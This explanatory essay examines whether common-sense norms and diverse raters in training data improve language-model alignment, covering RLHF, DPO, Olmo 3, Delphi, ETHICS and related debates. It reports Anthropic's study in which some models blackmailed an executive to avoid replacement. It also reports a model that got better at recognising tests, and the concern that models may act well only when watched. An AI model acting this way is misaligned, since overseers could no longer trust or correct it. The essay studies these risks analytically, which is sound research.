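# Adding common sense and demographic diversity to the training data of language models: does it improve alignment?

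## The proposal, and where values enter a model's training

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a large body of writing, then turn it into an assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini by training it further on examples of good answers and ratings of answers. People ask these assistants many questions that have no purely factual answer, such as how to refuse a relative, whether a country should admit more immigrants, or when a lie is kind. *Alignment* is the field that studies how to make these systems behave as people want. One proposal is to broaden what the models learn about values by adding everyday moral and social norms to their training text and collecting feedback from people who differ more in age, gender, ethnicity, politics, country and language.

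A popular version of the idea is Jeba Sania's essay *Making LLMs safer is more intuitive than you think* (2025), subtitled *How Common Sense and Diversity Improve AI Alignment*. Sania wrote it as a one-week project for a writing course at BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety. She argues by analogy, without an experiment, comparing three alignment methods to everyday situations. In constitutional AI, developers write down a set of values and have the model criticise and revise its own answers against them, as a teacher has students mark their drafts against a rubric. In task decomposition, copies of a model each do a small part of a job, which people can check separately, as a bakery owner checks the baking and the frosting. In debate, two models defend rival answers before a human judge, like two teenagers who both deny scratching the car.

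Sania concludes that alignment depends on ordinary reasoning, and that the field should look for it more widely because its researchers come mostly from parts of the Global North. Her examples are the Haudenosaunee principle of weighing a decision's effects on the next seven generations, the programmed death of damaged cells as a pattern for models that shut themselves down, and constitutional checks and balances as a pattern for models whose parts monitor one another.

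Nearly all of this concerns methods and the people who invent them. She mentions training data mainly as the older approach, writing that before generative AI, researchers aligned models chiefly by curating data. A laboratory could hire people from every continent and still train its models on the same English web pages, so the claim that broader data would make today's models better aligned needs its own evidence.

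The only reader to comment on the essay objects to the proposals themselves. A model can't shut down on recognising its own misalignment unless it can recognise it, and nobody knows how to build a model that can. The commenter compares the advice to telling someone who cannot swim to keep their head above water. The objection is sound against self-policing models but weaker against broader feedback, because a rater (a person who scores or compares answers for training) can call an answer cruel without a general theory of misalignment. But raters can only catch faults that show in the answer, and someone must still decide whose verdict stands when two raters disagree.

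Others share Sania's complaint about geography. Tattle (2025), a digital safety organisation, describes most writing and practice on AI trust and safety as coming from the Global North and centring on English-language models. *Algorithmic Coloniality and the Case for Relational Pluriversal Alignment* similarly argues that Eurocentric knowledge has long been treated as universal and other traditions as merely local.

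### One request, followed through training

Suppose a user writes that her mother-in-law wants to move in and asks for help saying no. In some places, it would be common sense for an assistant to take the couple's privacy for granted and help her word the refusal, while in others it would be common sense to take the care of an ageing parent for granted and ask what would make the arrangement bearable.

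Few developers publish enough to show where such a leaning would come from. The Allen Institute for AI does for its Olmo models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the data used at every stage of training.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge corpus, about 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3. Nobody grades the model's answers at this stage, so any human judgment enters through the choice of text. Olmo 3's team began with 252.6 billion web documents, dropped spam and adult sites, and kept only documents that a classifier marked as English. Another classifier scored quality, using question-and-answer collections and chatbot conversations as its examples of good text. The team sharply raised the share of science and software pages in the final mix because small trial models trained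 on more of them did better on its benchmarks. None of these choices was about families, but if the remaining pages on in-laws mostly assume that a couple lives alone, the model learns to predict text that assumes the same.

Midtraining comes next. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the word has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and the later training of the assistant. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the pretraining total, mostly selected web pages, mathematics, code, questions with answers, and worked reasoning. A developer could add a few thousand essays on what grown children owe their parents, and they would make up a far larger share of the midtraining data than of the pretraining corpus. For the same reason, Ettinger and colleagues hold small but valuable sources back for midtraining.

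Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers to example requests. Value judgments enter most directly here, since someone has to supply an actual reply about the mother-in-law. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model learned from about 2.25 million such examples, roughly 4% of them on safety. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, wrote the replies to the chat and safety prompts. The team removed examples whose reasoning contained too many Chinese characters or reflected "Chinese political values", and listed no filter for any other country's politics.

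Preference data come after the example answers and record which of two answers is better. A rater picks one of the two replies about the mother-in-law, and the model shifts a little towards firmness or accommodation. A single choice can reflect several judgments. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) includes a sample from PRISM, a public dataset, in which a user asks who the president of South Africa is. The rejected answer is "Jacob Zuma". The preferred one names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and suggests checking a recent source. The label does not show how much the correct name and the caution each contributed to the preference.

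Human raters need not be involved. To make preference pairs for Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues had a large Qwen model and one about fifty times smaller answer each of 200,000 prompts, and counted the large model's answer as the better one. They wanted the two answers in each pair to differ in reasoning skill. In the final stage, reinforcement learning, the same large model scored the open-ended chat answers with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. To use more varied raters, the team would first have had to add a step that involved them.

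### Reward models, RLHF and DPO

When developers do collect human preferences, they commonly use them in one of two ways. Liu and colleagues describe the longer one, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that gives a single number. They train this *reward model* on the preference data until it tends to give higher numbers to the answers that raters preferred. The assistant then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (often PPO) adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model copies human judgment imperfectly, a penalty keeps the assistant close to where it started, so that it doesn't drift towards answers that score well only because of the reward model's errors.

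Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model's probabilities.

Comparisons are popular because most people find it easier to say which of two replies is better than to write an ideal one. The drawback is that both methods, in their standard form, combine all the raters' preferences into one signal. If 60 of 100 raters favour the firm reply to the mother-in-law and 40 favour the accommodating one, the reward model gives each reply a single score, and the firm reply scores higher.

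### Which stage sets a model's stances

Which of these stages shapes a model's values matters a good deal to anyone who wants to broaden them. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked this directly by putting 550 questions on eleven contested topics to Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models at many points during post-training. The questions came from PRISM, whose contributors live in 75 countries. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing, and its labels matched those of two of the researchers on 92% of a sample of 100.

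Training on example answers changed the models' stances early and substantially. When one small Llama model was trained on WildChat, a set of real conversations with GPT-3.5, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, and nearly all of the shift happened in the first tenth of training. The same model became more supportive of immigration when trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions. Each shift matched the dataset's most common stance, as 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. The people who built these datasets wanted to teach models to follow instructions and had no particular ethics in mind.

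Preference training on two standard datasets changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect minimal, which slightly overstates their case, since PPO raised the probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 0.20. They attribute the small effect to the datasets, whose preferred and rejected answers differ mostly in tone and length and take much the same stance. To test this, they built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supports a position and the other opposes it. When the supportive answer was marked as better, DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53. PPO did not change it, because of the penalty for moving away from the starting model; a weaker penalty allowed more change.

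The interpretability team at Google DeepMind came to a similar view of Gemini in an informal 2026 post. The team took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and fine-tuned them only on example answers. These models scored similarly to the finished products on ethical dilemmas, unsafe replies, needless refusals and cheating at a programming task. The researchers do not extend the claim to other model families, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of pretraining from those of the example answers, because every model had both. In a follow-up, Google DeepMind adds that deleting example answers with a bad property often fails to remove that property from the model.

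This is a problem for the proposal, because a developer could recruit raters from 75 countries and still hardly change the model's stances if the answers those raters compare all share one stance.

### What counts as common sense, and whose diversity

*Common sense* here means what most people in a community take for granted, and its different kinds behave differently as training data. Physical common sense is about objects, for instance that a hospital bed will not go up a spiral staircase. Social common sense is about how people react, for instance that refusing by text message will hurt the mother-in-law more than refusing in conversation. Moral common sense is about what is acceptable, such as whether a son may turn his mother away. A model with plenty of physical and social common sense can use it to support almost any answer to a moral question. Moral norms also vary, even between neighbours,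 whereas physical facts hold in every country. Because of these differences, it matters which kind the computer scientist Yejin Choi and others mean when they argue that models need more common sense.

Diversity also has several meanings here, since the text, the raters and the researchers can each be more varied. Varied text changes what the model learns from, and a filter that keeps only English limits that variety before anyone looks at content. Varied raters change which answers are preferred, provided that humans do the rating and the answers differ in something they care about. Varied researchers, Sania's main concern, may change which problems the field studies and which methods it tries, but the effect on any given model is indirect and much harder to measure.

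### Three meanings of "better alignment"

Whether any of this improves alignment depends on what "alignment" means, and the literature uses the word loosely. *Scopes of Alignment* (2025) borrows the phrase "empty signifier" to describe it as a term that different parties have filled with different goals. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes research on aligning models with human values for rarely defining values. Most of the debate over broader data involves three meanings of alignment.

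*Harm avoidance* means that the model produces less toxic, biased or dangerous output. This is close to what companies usually aim for. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set their goals, found that almost every project based its goals on helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. In the running example, the assistant does not insult the mother-in-law or suggest frightening her off.

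*Representation of views* means that the model's answers reflect the range of opinion in some population. A single reply about the mother-in-law cannot show this, so researchers have to ask the model many such questions and compare its answers with survey results.

*Intended conduct* means that the model pursues what its principals (the people it acts for) actually mean, including in new and high-stakes situations. *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the alignment problem as behaviour that departs from what designers intended or users expected. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) describes the aim as "robust reasonable compliance", not love for humanity. An assistant with access to the user's email would fail to meet this standard if it wrote to the mother-in-law unasked, however politely.

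A model can improve on one of these and get worse on another. Suppose developers train an assistant to stay neutral on every contested question. It gives fewer offensive answers, so harm avoidance improves. But if most people in the country hold a firm view on immigration, representation of views gets worse, because few of them would give a neutral answer. The models that Bhatia and colleagues trained on WildChat moved toward neutrality, though the researchers did not test them for harm or compare their answers with an opinion survey.

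Olmo 3 also reports a split between two scores, though a less clear one. When Ettinger and colleagues extended the reinforcement learning of their 32-billion-parameter model from 750 to 2,300 steps, its safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6, while its score on AlpacaEval, which records how often a judging model prefers its answers, fell from 74.2 to 69.1. AlpacaEval is at best a rough proxy for whether users got the answer they wanted, and it doesn't measure the range of views in a population. The evidence on whether users got what they wanted is also mixed, because the model became better at following explicit instructions over the same run.

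## Why more common sense might make a model safer, and why it might not

Much of the case for adding common sense to training data is that it could help a model do what people intend. People leave most of what they want unsaid, and a model that has learned their assumptions should be better at inferring the rest. Critics answer that a model can learn a norm and still not follow it.

### Missing norms

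Choi, in *Why AI Is Incredibly Smart and Shockingly Stupid*, a 2023 TED talk, argues from a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A machine told to make as many paperclips as possible kills people and uses their bodies as material. Adding the rule "do not kill humans" doesn't help much, because the machine might then kill all the trees, and nobody could list everything else it should leave alone. Choi compares the unspoken rules behind language to dark matter, which nobody can see but which bends the path of light. Her argument comes to this:

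1. Any instruction leaves out most of what the speaker wants respected.
2. People fill the gap with norms that they rarely state.
3. A machine without those norms will fill the gap in some other way, and the result will sometimes be harmful.
4. Training ever larger models on raw web text will not reliably supply the norms.
5. So developers should teach norms directly, with written examples and human judgments that anyone can inspect.

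The first two premises are hard to dispute. For example, a user who wants help writing a letter to refuse her mother-in-law doesn't add that it shouldn't use a made-up illness as an excuse.

As evidence for the claim about scale, Choi gives three mistakes by GPT-4, which was OpenAI's newest model at the time. Asked how long 30 pieces of clothing take to dry in the sun if five take five hours, GPT-4 answered 30 hours. Asked to measure six litres with a 12-litre jug and a six-litre jug, it produced a long series of pourings. It also said that cycling over a bridge suspended above nails and broken glass would probably cause a flat tyre.

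These mistakes show gaps in physical common sense, but Choi's conclusion is about moral norms. A model could fail questions about laundry and still know that stealing is wrong. The mistakes also come from a single 2023 model, so they aren't evidence about its successors. If a 2026 model got all three puzzles right, that wouldn't show much either, because the puzzles have been public for years and the model may have learned the answers. A fair test would need new puzzles of the same kind. Choi anticipates the objection that developers can fix such errors by training the model on similar examples, and asks why that should be necessary when children don't need them.

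Her claims about scale are more cautious than the talk's title suggests. She grants that larger models keep acquiring more commonsense knowledge and, when pressed by the host, said that nobody yet knows whether scale alone can give them all of it. She also objects that only a few companies can afford the largest models and that outsiders can't inspect what those models learned from, which would be a problem even if scale worked. That is a good reason to publish collections of norms, as her group has done, but it doesn't show that the norms make a model safer.

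A model may also have the relevant knowledge but not use it. In *Common Sense vs. Morality*, Purkayastha, Kushare and colleagues (2026) listed 88 contradictions of common sense, such as moonlight on the night of a new moon or a kindergarten pupil with a natural beard. They had a large Llama model write short stories around them, each ending in a question about what someone should do or think. Two annotators removed the weak stories, leaving 802. The researchers gave these to ten small models (0.5 to 8 billion parameters) from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and another model checked whether each reply mentioned the contradiction.

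When the prompt asked only for a short answer, the best model, Llama 8B, caught 26.1% of the contradictions. It caught 84.5% when the prompt also asked it to point out any logical contradictions. Llama 8B evidently had most of the knowledge it needed but seldom pointed out contradictions unless asked. The smallest Gemma model improved only from 1.6% to 18.4%, so it may have had less of that knowledge.

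Llama 8B also did worse when the contradiction concerned the narrator (22.0%) than when it concerned another character (30.1%). Purkayastha and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to believe narrators, which would matter for assistants because users narrate their own requests. Their results need some care, though, because the overall score for Qwen 7B (13.5%) is the sum of the two scores it should average (5.7% and 7.8%).

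The researchers suggest that safety and value training overrode the models' common sense. Their experiment cannot show this, because every model they tested had already been through post-training, and they had no stories with the same contradictions but no dilemma. Some of the dilemmas are also barely moral. In the new-moon story, for example, the narrator wonders whether to stay in the garden or go indoors and finish some work. A prompt that asks for a short answer might also lead a model to leave out a remark about the moon.

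Still, the gap between the two prompts matters when choosing training data. Suppose the user says that her mother-in-law's hospital bed will go in the room at the top of the spiral staircase. If the model can work out that the bed won't fit but doesn't mention it, it needs training that rewards it for pointing out such problems more than it needs additional text about staircases.

### Broader decisions and broader settings

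In *Broadening the training set for alignment*, Seth Herd (2026) asks how well models' training carries over to new situations. He worked for about two decades in a laboratory that built neural networks as models of the brain, and he explains the problem using the example of a network that learns to recognise forks.

Recognizing a fork from the training data under slightly different lighting is easy for the network. A new fork of a similar design is a little harder, and Herd thinks most evaluations of language models are about this far from the training data. A network that has seen forks with three tines and with five, but never four, will recognize a four-tined fork if it has learned that tines and a handle make a fork. A six-tined fork is outside the range of its training data on one important dimension, and the network may well get it wrong. A two-tined wooden fork, seen from below through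 a glass table against the light, is unfamiliar in almost every way. Herd thinks that training a model as a chatbot and hoping it will behave well when running the world is roughly like this last case.

He argues that networks act most reliably on cases close to their training examples, but that assistants' training includes few decisions about evading control, revising their own goals or taking power. Developers could generate such decisions and mix in a small proportion of them at little cost. He concludes that they should, since the alternative is to hope that good behavior in small tasks will extend to large ones.

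Developers would broaden the training in two ways. First, they would add new kinds of decision, such as what to do when a user argues convincingly that the model should copy itself out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster, or when the model realises that it could steer the people around it towards a world that most of them would like better. Second, they would vary things that should not affect the decision, such as the length of a conversation, its details and how much room the model has to reason. Herd compares this to putting random patterns on the objects in the training images. He mentions CAD2RL, a 2016 project that trained a system to fly in a simulator. Varying the simulator's wall colours, lighting and furniture greatly helped the system cope with the real world.

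This proposal differs from adding everyday norms, though both could be called broader data. Ten thousand more judgments about in-laws, queues and borrowed tools would show the model how to be considerate in more settings, but none would involve deciding whether to escape its developer. In Herd's account, such judgments mostly add examples where the training data already has many, and they help with rare decisions only if the model learns a principle that covers both the everyday cases and the rare ones.

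The argument also assumes that developers can tell which dimensions matter. One commenter asks how anyone would identify them when a model's inputs are long strings of tokens. The space of possible inputs is so large that covering even slightly more of it might spread the examples very thin. Herd replies that he doesn't know and doubts that anyone does. As an example of what could go wrong, he says a network may represent honesty in general separately from honesty when someone can check. Training for honesty could then mainly strengthen the narrower habit.

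Developers also have to decide what they want a model to do in unusual cases. Herd describes a hypothetical future Claude, otherwise flawless, that notices humans are a tiny share of the beings it could help or harm. Adding more examples to the training data can't settle what Claude should do next until someone has chosen the right answer.

Herd gives another reason for caution, which is that lessons about a model's goals may conflict with the rest of its training. If developers trained a model to seek power ruthlessly and reason extremely well, then finished with a few lessons in which it concludes that it is a helpful assistant who would never seek power, Herd expects that it would eventually work out that it was mistaken about its goals. He says such lessons amount to a lie. Real training is less extreme, but he worries that it leans the same way, because developers also train models to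 solve hard problems and increase user engagement. If nothing else in training strongly opposes the lessons, they could instead settle a question about the model's goals that was still open. But, as he says, nobody seems to know what it means for a system this messy to have a true goal.

The most damaging objection came from a commenter, who wrote that Anthropic had already done almost exactly what Herd proposes when it trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the model became better at recognising tests. Herd had assumed that the model met similar tests by accident during pretraining. After the comment, he agreed that Anthropic seemed to have aimed its training at high-stakes behaviour much as he recommends, and that the attempt appeared to have backfired. His concession is some evidence for the objection, since it goes against his own proposal. But neither he nor the commenter compares the model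 with one trained identically except for the high-stakes scenarios, so something else may have made it better at recognising tests.

The mechanism is still plausible. Scenes in which an assistant could seize power tend to look staged. If the training scenes resemble one another, a model can learn to behave well in scenes like those. It will then pass evaluations built from similar scenes, but its behavior elsewhere might not change. Herd suggests varying the settings much more, though he isn't sure how much that would help.

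Another commenter asks why a developer with a process that generates plenty of good decisions would not simply use that process to run the assistant. Herd answers that training on the results takes less compute at the time of use, and that it puts the judgments into the model's weights, where they would be harder for a capable model to ignore than a prompt.

### Knowing a norm and caring about it

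An AI that killed people in pursuit of its goals would clearly violate moral norms, Choi told TIME in 2023. She still thinks that developers have to find a better way to teach such norms, and calls current training a kind of "whack-a-mole". Others go further and argue that capable systems will be safe more or less automatically:

1. An AI that makes good plans in the real world must have common sense.
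2. It is common sense that killing people is wrong.
3. So an AI that makes good plans will not kill people.

The argument depends on an AI following moral norms because it has the common sense to plan well. Planning does require it to know that fire burns and, if it deals with people, that they condemn killing. But an AI can use its knowledge of a norm to plan without holding itself to that norm. A swindler, for example, needs to understand honesty well to predict what his victims will trust.

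A better version of the argument is that a training method that teaches a model that fire burns might also teach it not to kill. This may fail because a system can use one process to predict what will happen and another to rate what it should do. Observing what happens eventually corrects a bad prediction but doesn't correct a bad rating in the same way, so the rating depends on what the developers chose to reward and what the model learned from those rewards.

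This became a public dispute after GPT-4 came out. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about advanced AI, used to illustrate its dangers with wishes that go wrong. In an essay by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky, someone wishes for his mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, and a genie can satisfy the wish without saving her. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) observed that GPT-4, unlike the genie, generally does what its user meant, and that when asked whether an outcome is good or bad, it answers nearly as sensibly as an average person.

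Matthew Barnett argued that MIRI had expected it to be hard both to write down a function that captures what people value and to get a machine to pursue it. He thought GPT-4 had made the first task look much easier, because a program could ask the model. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. A year later, he said his wording had been careless and restated the point more simply. People had feared machines that would follow instructions so literally that the results would be disastrous, he said, and current language models usually don't do this.

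Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that he had never expected a superintelligent system to have trouble predicting what people approve of. He thought the hard part was getting the right values into its preferences, and that the complexity of those values made this harder. Someone else argued that asking GPT-4 what is good is like dialling a random telephone number and asking whoever picks up. Nobody thinks the telephone solves alignment, so they saw no reason to think GPT-4 does. A defender of Barnett answered that the person on the phone is slow and knows little about the decision, while a language model could be part of the system that makes it.

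According to one reply, a very powerful system should have qualities such as having little impact and accepting correction, but the training text lacks these because ordinary people do not have such values. If that is right, everyday norms are the wrong thing to add. A commenter disagrees, saying that people often discuss these ideas and that accepting correction is largely a more elaborate version of doing what certain people tell you.

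Another reply is that whether a model learns the desired goal depends on how simple that goal is for the model compared with other goals that would earn the same scores in training. Teaching a model more about human norms makes both "act well" and "look as though you act well" easier for it to represent, and nobody knows in advance which goal this will simplify more.

Vojta Kovarik, another participant, thinks that current models do care about people's preferences, but that it is unclear whether they do so robustly. A model might also care about other things, misread what people want in a new situation, or stop behaving well after running for a long time inside a more powerful system. He says he would change his view if developers could make models that nobody can trick into breaking their rules, without relying on filters. Whether developers can do this is a more useful question than whether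 a model "really" cares, because people can test it.

*Agentic Misalignment*, a study Anthropic published in June 2025, put models from several developers in charge of email at fictional companies and engineered a conflict. In one case, the model learned that an executive was about to have it replaced and was having an affair. Some models blackmailed him. In some of these runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that blackmail was unethical and did it anyway. Explicit instructions against such behaviour made it less common but did not eliminate it.

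The researchers deliberately left the models few good options, so the results do not indicate how often assistants resort to blackmail in ordinary use. A model's written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to what drives its choice. But if the model itself says that blackmail is wrong, ignorance of the norm can't explain its choice, and more text saying so would repeat what it already knows. Examples of an assistant in the same position declining to use what it knows for blackmail, or rewards for declining, have a better chance of working because they train the choice.

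A model may also be safe without having motives much like human ones. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that models most need a disposition to reject harmful options when they become available, and that they don't have to want the same long-term outcomes as people. On this view, training on a wide range of human norms is one way to produce that disposition, and developers might find another.

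### Doing a task as meant

A model that only has to carry out tasks as people meant them may not need a theory of what is good. Some researchers see this as the main attraction of common sense. For example, a person who asks for an investment plan with good returns and limited risk wants only that plan. A general method for getting models to interpret such requests correctly would leave questions of moral philosophy to users.

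Sceptics reply that common sense is full of moral judgments. Understanding what someone meant by "look after my mother" requires a view on what an adult child owes a parent, and an AI that works as a carer, a personal assistant or a lawyer will often get such requests. If the sceptics are right, building a machine that follows common sense could be about as hard as defining the good.

The usual answer is that common sense can be learned without a theory of it. Children learn it without any view on the foundations of ethics, and a program that imitated people well enough would have to absorb much of it too. Developers couldn't build such a program if they knew nothing about humans, but they have an enormous record of the effects of human common sense.

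Children also learn right from wrong, though, so it isn't obvious why common sense should be safer to rely on than morality. The reply is that the danger depends on how hard the system pursues its goal. A machine that pursues a child's idea of the good as far as possible will run into every flaw in that idea, while one whose common sense includes knowing when to stop can be wrong about many details and still do limited damage. I find this the most persuasive part of the case for common sense.

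This argument assumes that common sense governs the goal as well as the steps. Suppose someone asks a machine for the best spaceship it can build. If its common sense applies to the goal, it might build a good one and stop, since nobody wants the whole galaxy turned into a spaceship. Otherwise it might carry on indefinitely, even though each step looks sensible.

Tan Zhi Xuan, an MIT doctoral student who studies how AI agents could learn social norms, gives norms a larger role. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Beyond Preference Alignment*, Zhi Xuan criticises aligning AI with people's preferences and proposes systems that fill particular roles, guided by social consensus. An assistant would then follow the limits people expect of its role, much as a nurse or an accountant does. Someone still has to find out what the consensus is, and there may not be one on some subjects, such as mothers-in-law.

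### What an experiment could show

If Choi is right, a model with extra training on norms should take vague instructions literally in harmful ways less often than an otherwise identical model trained on the same amount of ordinary text instead. This difference should persist as the models get larger. If it shrinks towards zero, larger models learn the norms without the extra training.

Herd's argument is a reason to leave entire kinds of decision out of training and use them as tests. For example, developers could train a model on scenarios about copying itself and revising its goals, then test it on chances to gain influence over people. If the model improved on those tests, that would be evidence that it had learned a general lesson. But it might only have learned to spot tests, so developers would need some versions that look staged and others that look like routine work. A model that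 could only spot tests would do well on the staged versions and no better than before on the rest.

If knowing what is right is different from caring about it, a model's score on moral questions can rise while its conduct under pressure stays the same. Work on Delphi, a model from Choi's group that judges everyday situations, and ETHICS, a set of test questions about morality, mainly measures knowledge. To test this, researchers would have to measure conduct in the same models, and compare the effects of text that states norms with those of text that shows an assistant following them. Experiments that add stories of well-behaved AI to pretraining data come closer to this test.

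Common sense might limit a model's goals or only its methods. To test which, researchers could give a model an open-ended task with steadily more money, time and access, and record whether it stops when a reasonable person would.

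## Adding everyday moral norms as training examples

Choi wants developers to teach norms directly, and the simplest way is to write them down as labelled examples. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers built large collections of these examples, and Choi worked on several of them. In a typical item, a crowdworker (someone who does small paid tasks online) judges a short description of a situation. Models trained on such items became good at predicting the workers' judgments, but few of the projects tested whether the models also behaved better.

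### From a situation to a labelled example

For *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) gathered 104,000 one-sentence situations. More than half were post titles from two Reddit forums where people confess things or ask whether they behaved badly. The rest came from a collection of short stories and from headlines of the advice column Dear Abby.

One headline, "Gentle Nudge Has Not Worked to Dislodge Mom From House", is close to the mother-in-law's case. A worker given such a headline writes one to five rules of thumb, as if explaining good and bad behaviour to a five-year-old. Each rule must contain an action and a judgment of it, and must make sense to someone who hasn't seen the headline. For example, the worker might write "It's good to care for the elderly", one of the researchers' sample rules.

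Another worker then splits the rule into the action (caring for the elderly) and the judgment (it's good). They also fill in a form on how good or bad the action is according to the rule, what share of people would agree, whether the action is legal and how much cultural pressure surrounds it. For this rule, the answers might be "good", over 90%, "legal" and "pressure for". Workers record the rule's judgment even when they disagree with it, and can show their disagreement by lowering their estimate of how many people share that judgment.

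A change of context can reverse the label. Most workers would probably call it bad to throw an ageing parent out of the house. But if the headline added that the parent had been robbing the family, a worker might write that relatives may cut off someone who commits serious crimes, which is another of the sample rules. Often the new detail adds a conflicting rule without removing the old one. For "punching someone", Forbes and colleagues give the rule that it is unacceptable to injure a person. For "punching a friend who stole from me", they keep that rule and add three more, including that it is OK to want revenge.

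The 292,000 rules in the finished dataset came from only 137 workers, of whom 89% identified as white and 94% had lived in the United States for at least ten years. The public version leaves out who supplied each rule, so a model trained on it learns that something is good or rude without learning who holds that view. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) relies on the workers' gender, age and income, which the dataset's creators supplied on request.

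Forbes and colleagues trained several language models to write rules for situations that were not in the training data. Human raters scored the relevance of each rule from 1 to 3. Google's T5 averaged 2.78 when it could choose its own labels, compared with 1.25 for rules picked at random. The models did worse when they had to write a rule that matched labels set in advance. The best score for cultural pressure was 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a model could write a relevant rule and still misjudge how strongly people feel about it.

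### ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge

In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duty, virtue, well-being and commonsense morality. They describe it as a way to measure a model's moral knowledge and consider it too small to teach a model that knowledge.

For the commonsense part, workers in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote short scenarios in which the narrator does something clearly wrong, and similar ones in which the narrator does not. Other workers relabelled them, and the researchers removed those with low agreement. Longer scenarios came from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. The researchers kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement.

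This filter gives the test reliable answers, but it also removes the questions on which people most want advice. It would probably remove a post about refusing to house a mother-in-law, because voters would disagree. Hendrycks and colleagues did keep about 1,000 contested posts to see whether a model's uncertainty could separate them from the clear ones. The best model scored 69% on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

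The researchers fine-tuned four language models, the largest of which were state of the art at the time. RoBERTa-large got 90.4% of the ordinary commonsense questions right, but only 63.4% of a harder set. GPT-3, given just a few examples in its prompt, scored 73.3% and 66.0%. It beat the fine-tuned models on the hard questions, an early sign that a large model can learn a good deal about morality from general text. But the comparison somewhat favours GPT-3, because the researchers built the hard set from questions that small versions of BERT and RoBERTa had got wrong, and larger models of the same families may share their weaknesses.

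Small changes of wording could also change a verdict. When the narrator "advised" a woman to undergo sterilisation to improve the gene pool, one model gave a 37% probability that this was clearly wrong. The probability rose to 63% when "advised" was changed to "commanded". This is partly defensible, since people might also think the command worse. But when the sentence named the woman, changing "Lauren" to "Ruth" lowered the probability from 55% to 46%, a difference with no moral explanation.

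The same model was 97% confident that converting human bodies into atoms for paperclips was wrong. Its confidence fell to 59% when the narrator had been asked to make as many paperclips as possible and complied by using atoms from human bodies. A safety check that is less confident an act is wrong when the act follows an instruction would be weakest against a machine like Bostrom's, which does harm by following instructions.

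### Delphi and the Commonsense Norm Bank

The Allen Institute for AI trained a model called Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million moral judgments. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes how the team built this collection from existing datasets and kept the crowdworkers' verdicts unchanged. The latest published account is *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, by Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025).

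About 1.5 million of the Norm Bank's items come from Social Chemistry, so the judgments of 137 people account for nearly nine-tenths of the collection. Most of the rest come from Moral Stories, a set of short narratives that builds on Social Chemistry's rules. ETHICS contributes 21,000 items, and a dataset on social bias contributes 28,000.

Jiang and colleagues started with an 11-billion-parameter version of T5 that had already been trained on questions about physical and social common sense. They reasoned that judging whether to ask a child to touch a socket with a coin requires knowledge of live wires. They then trained the model on the Norm Bank to give short moral judgments. The resulting model, Delphi, classifies killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

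On examples held back from training, Delphi's answers matched the workers' 92.8% of the time. GPT-4 scored 79.5% and GPT-3 60.2%, both without examples in the prompt. Jiang and colleagues conclude that AI systems need explicit teaching from "moral textbooks". But Delphi was trained on examples from the same sources and in the same format as the test. With 30 examples in its prompt, GPT-3 scored 82.8%, higher than GPT-4 without any.

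Delphi's learning curve also weakens the conclusion. Delphi reached 86.9% after training on 0.1% of the examples, at most about 1,700 items, and the other 99.9% added only about six points. The starting model probably already had much of the relevant knowledge, and the first examples taught it what kind of answer to give.

The results on bias make a better case for adding data, if the data is chosen carefully. Jiang and colleagues combined 213 social groups with 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and checked whether Delphi's output affirmed that each group has each right. It failed to do so in 1.3% of cases, most often for poor and homeless people and for people from places such as North Korea. When the sentences said that people *should* have the right, failures fell to 0.2%. Some of the original failures may therefore reflect actual conditions, such as many poor people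 not owning property.

The team then collected judgments on questions that Delphi had got wrong in its public demonstration, many of them about race and other social identities. Training on these judgments cut the failure rate for the original wording from 1.3% to 0.7%.

### The dispute over Delphi

In October 2021, the Allen Institute put Delphi online, where anyone could ask it for a moral judgment. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children as reasonable, $15,000 or $15 million as okay, and $15 billion as wasteful. Visitors also easily got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers. The institute added a disclaimer to the website within days.

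Delphi's developers had found similar failures. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* quotes their report that Delphi labeled torturing a cat "in secret" as cruel, but torturing one "if others don't see it" as okay. Delphi also labeled genocide as wrong, but genocide "if it creates jobs" as okay.

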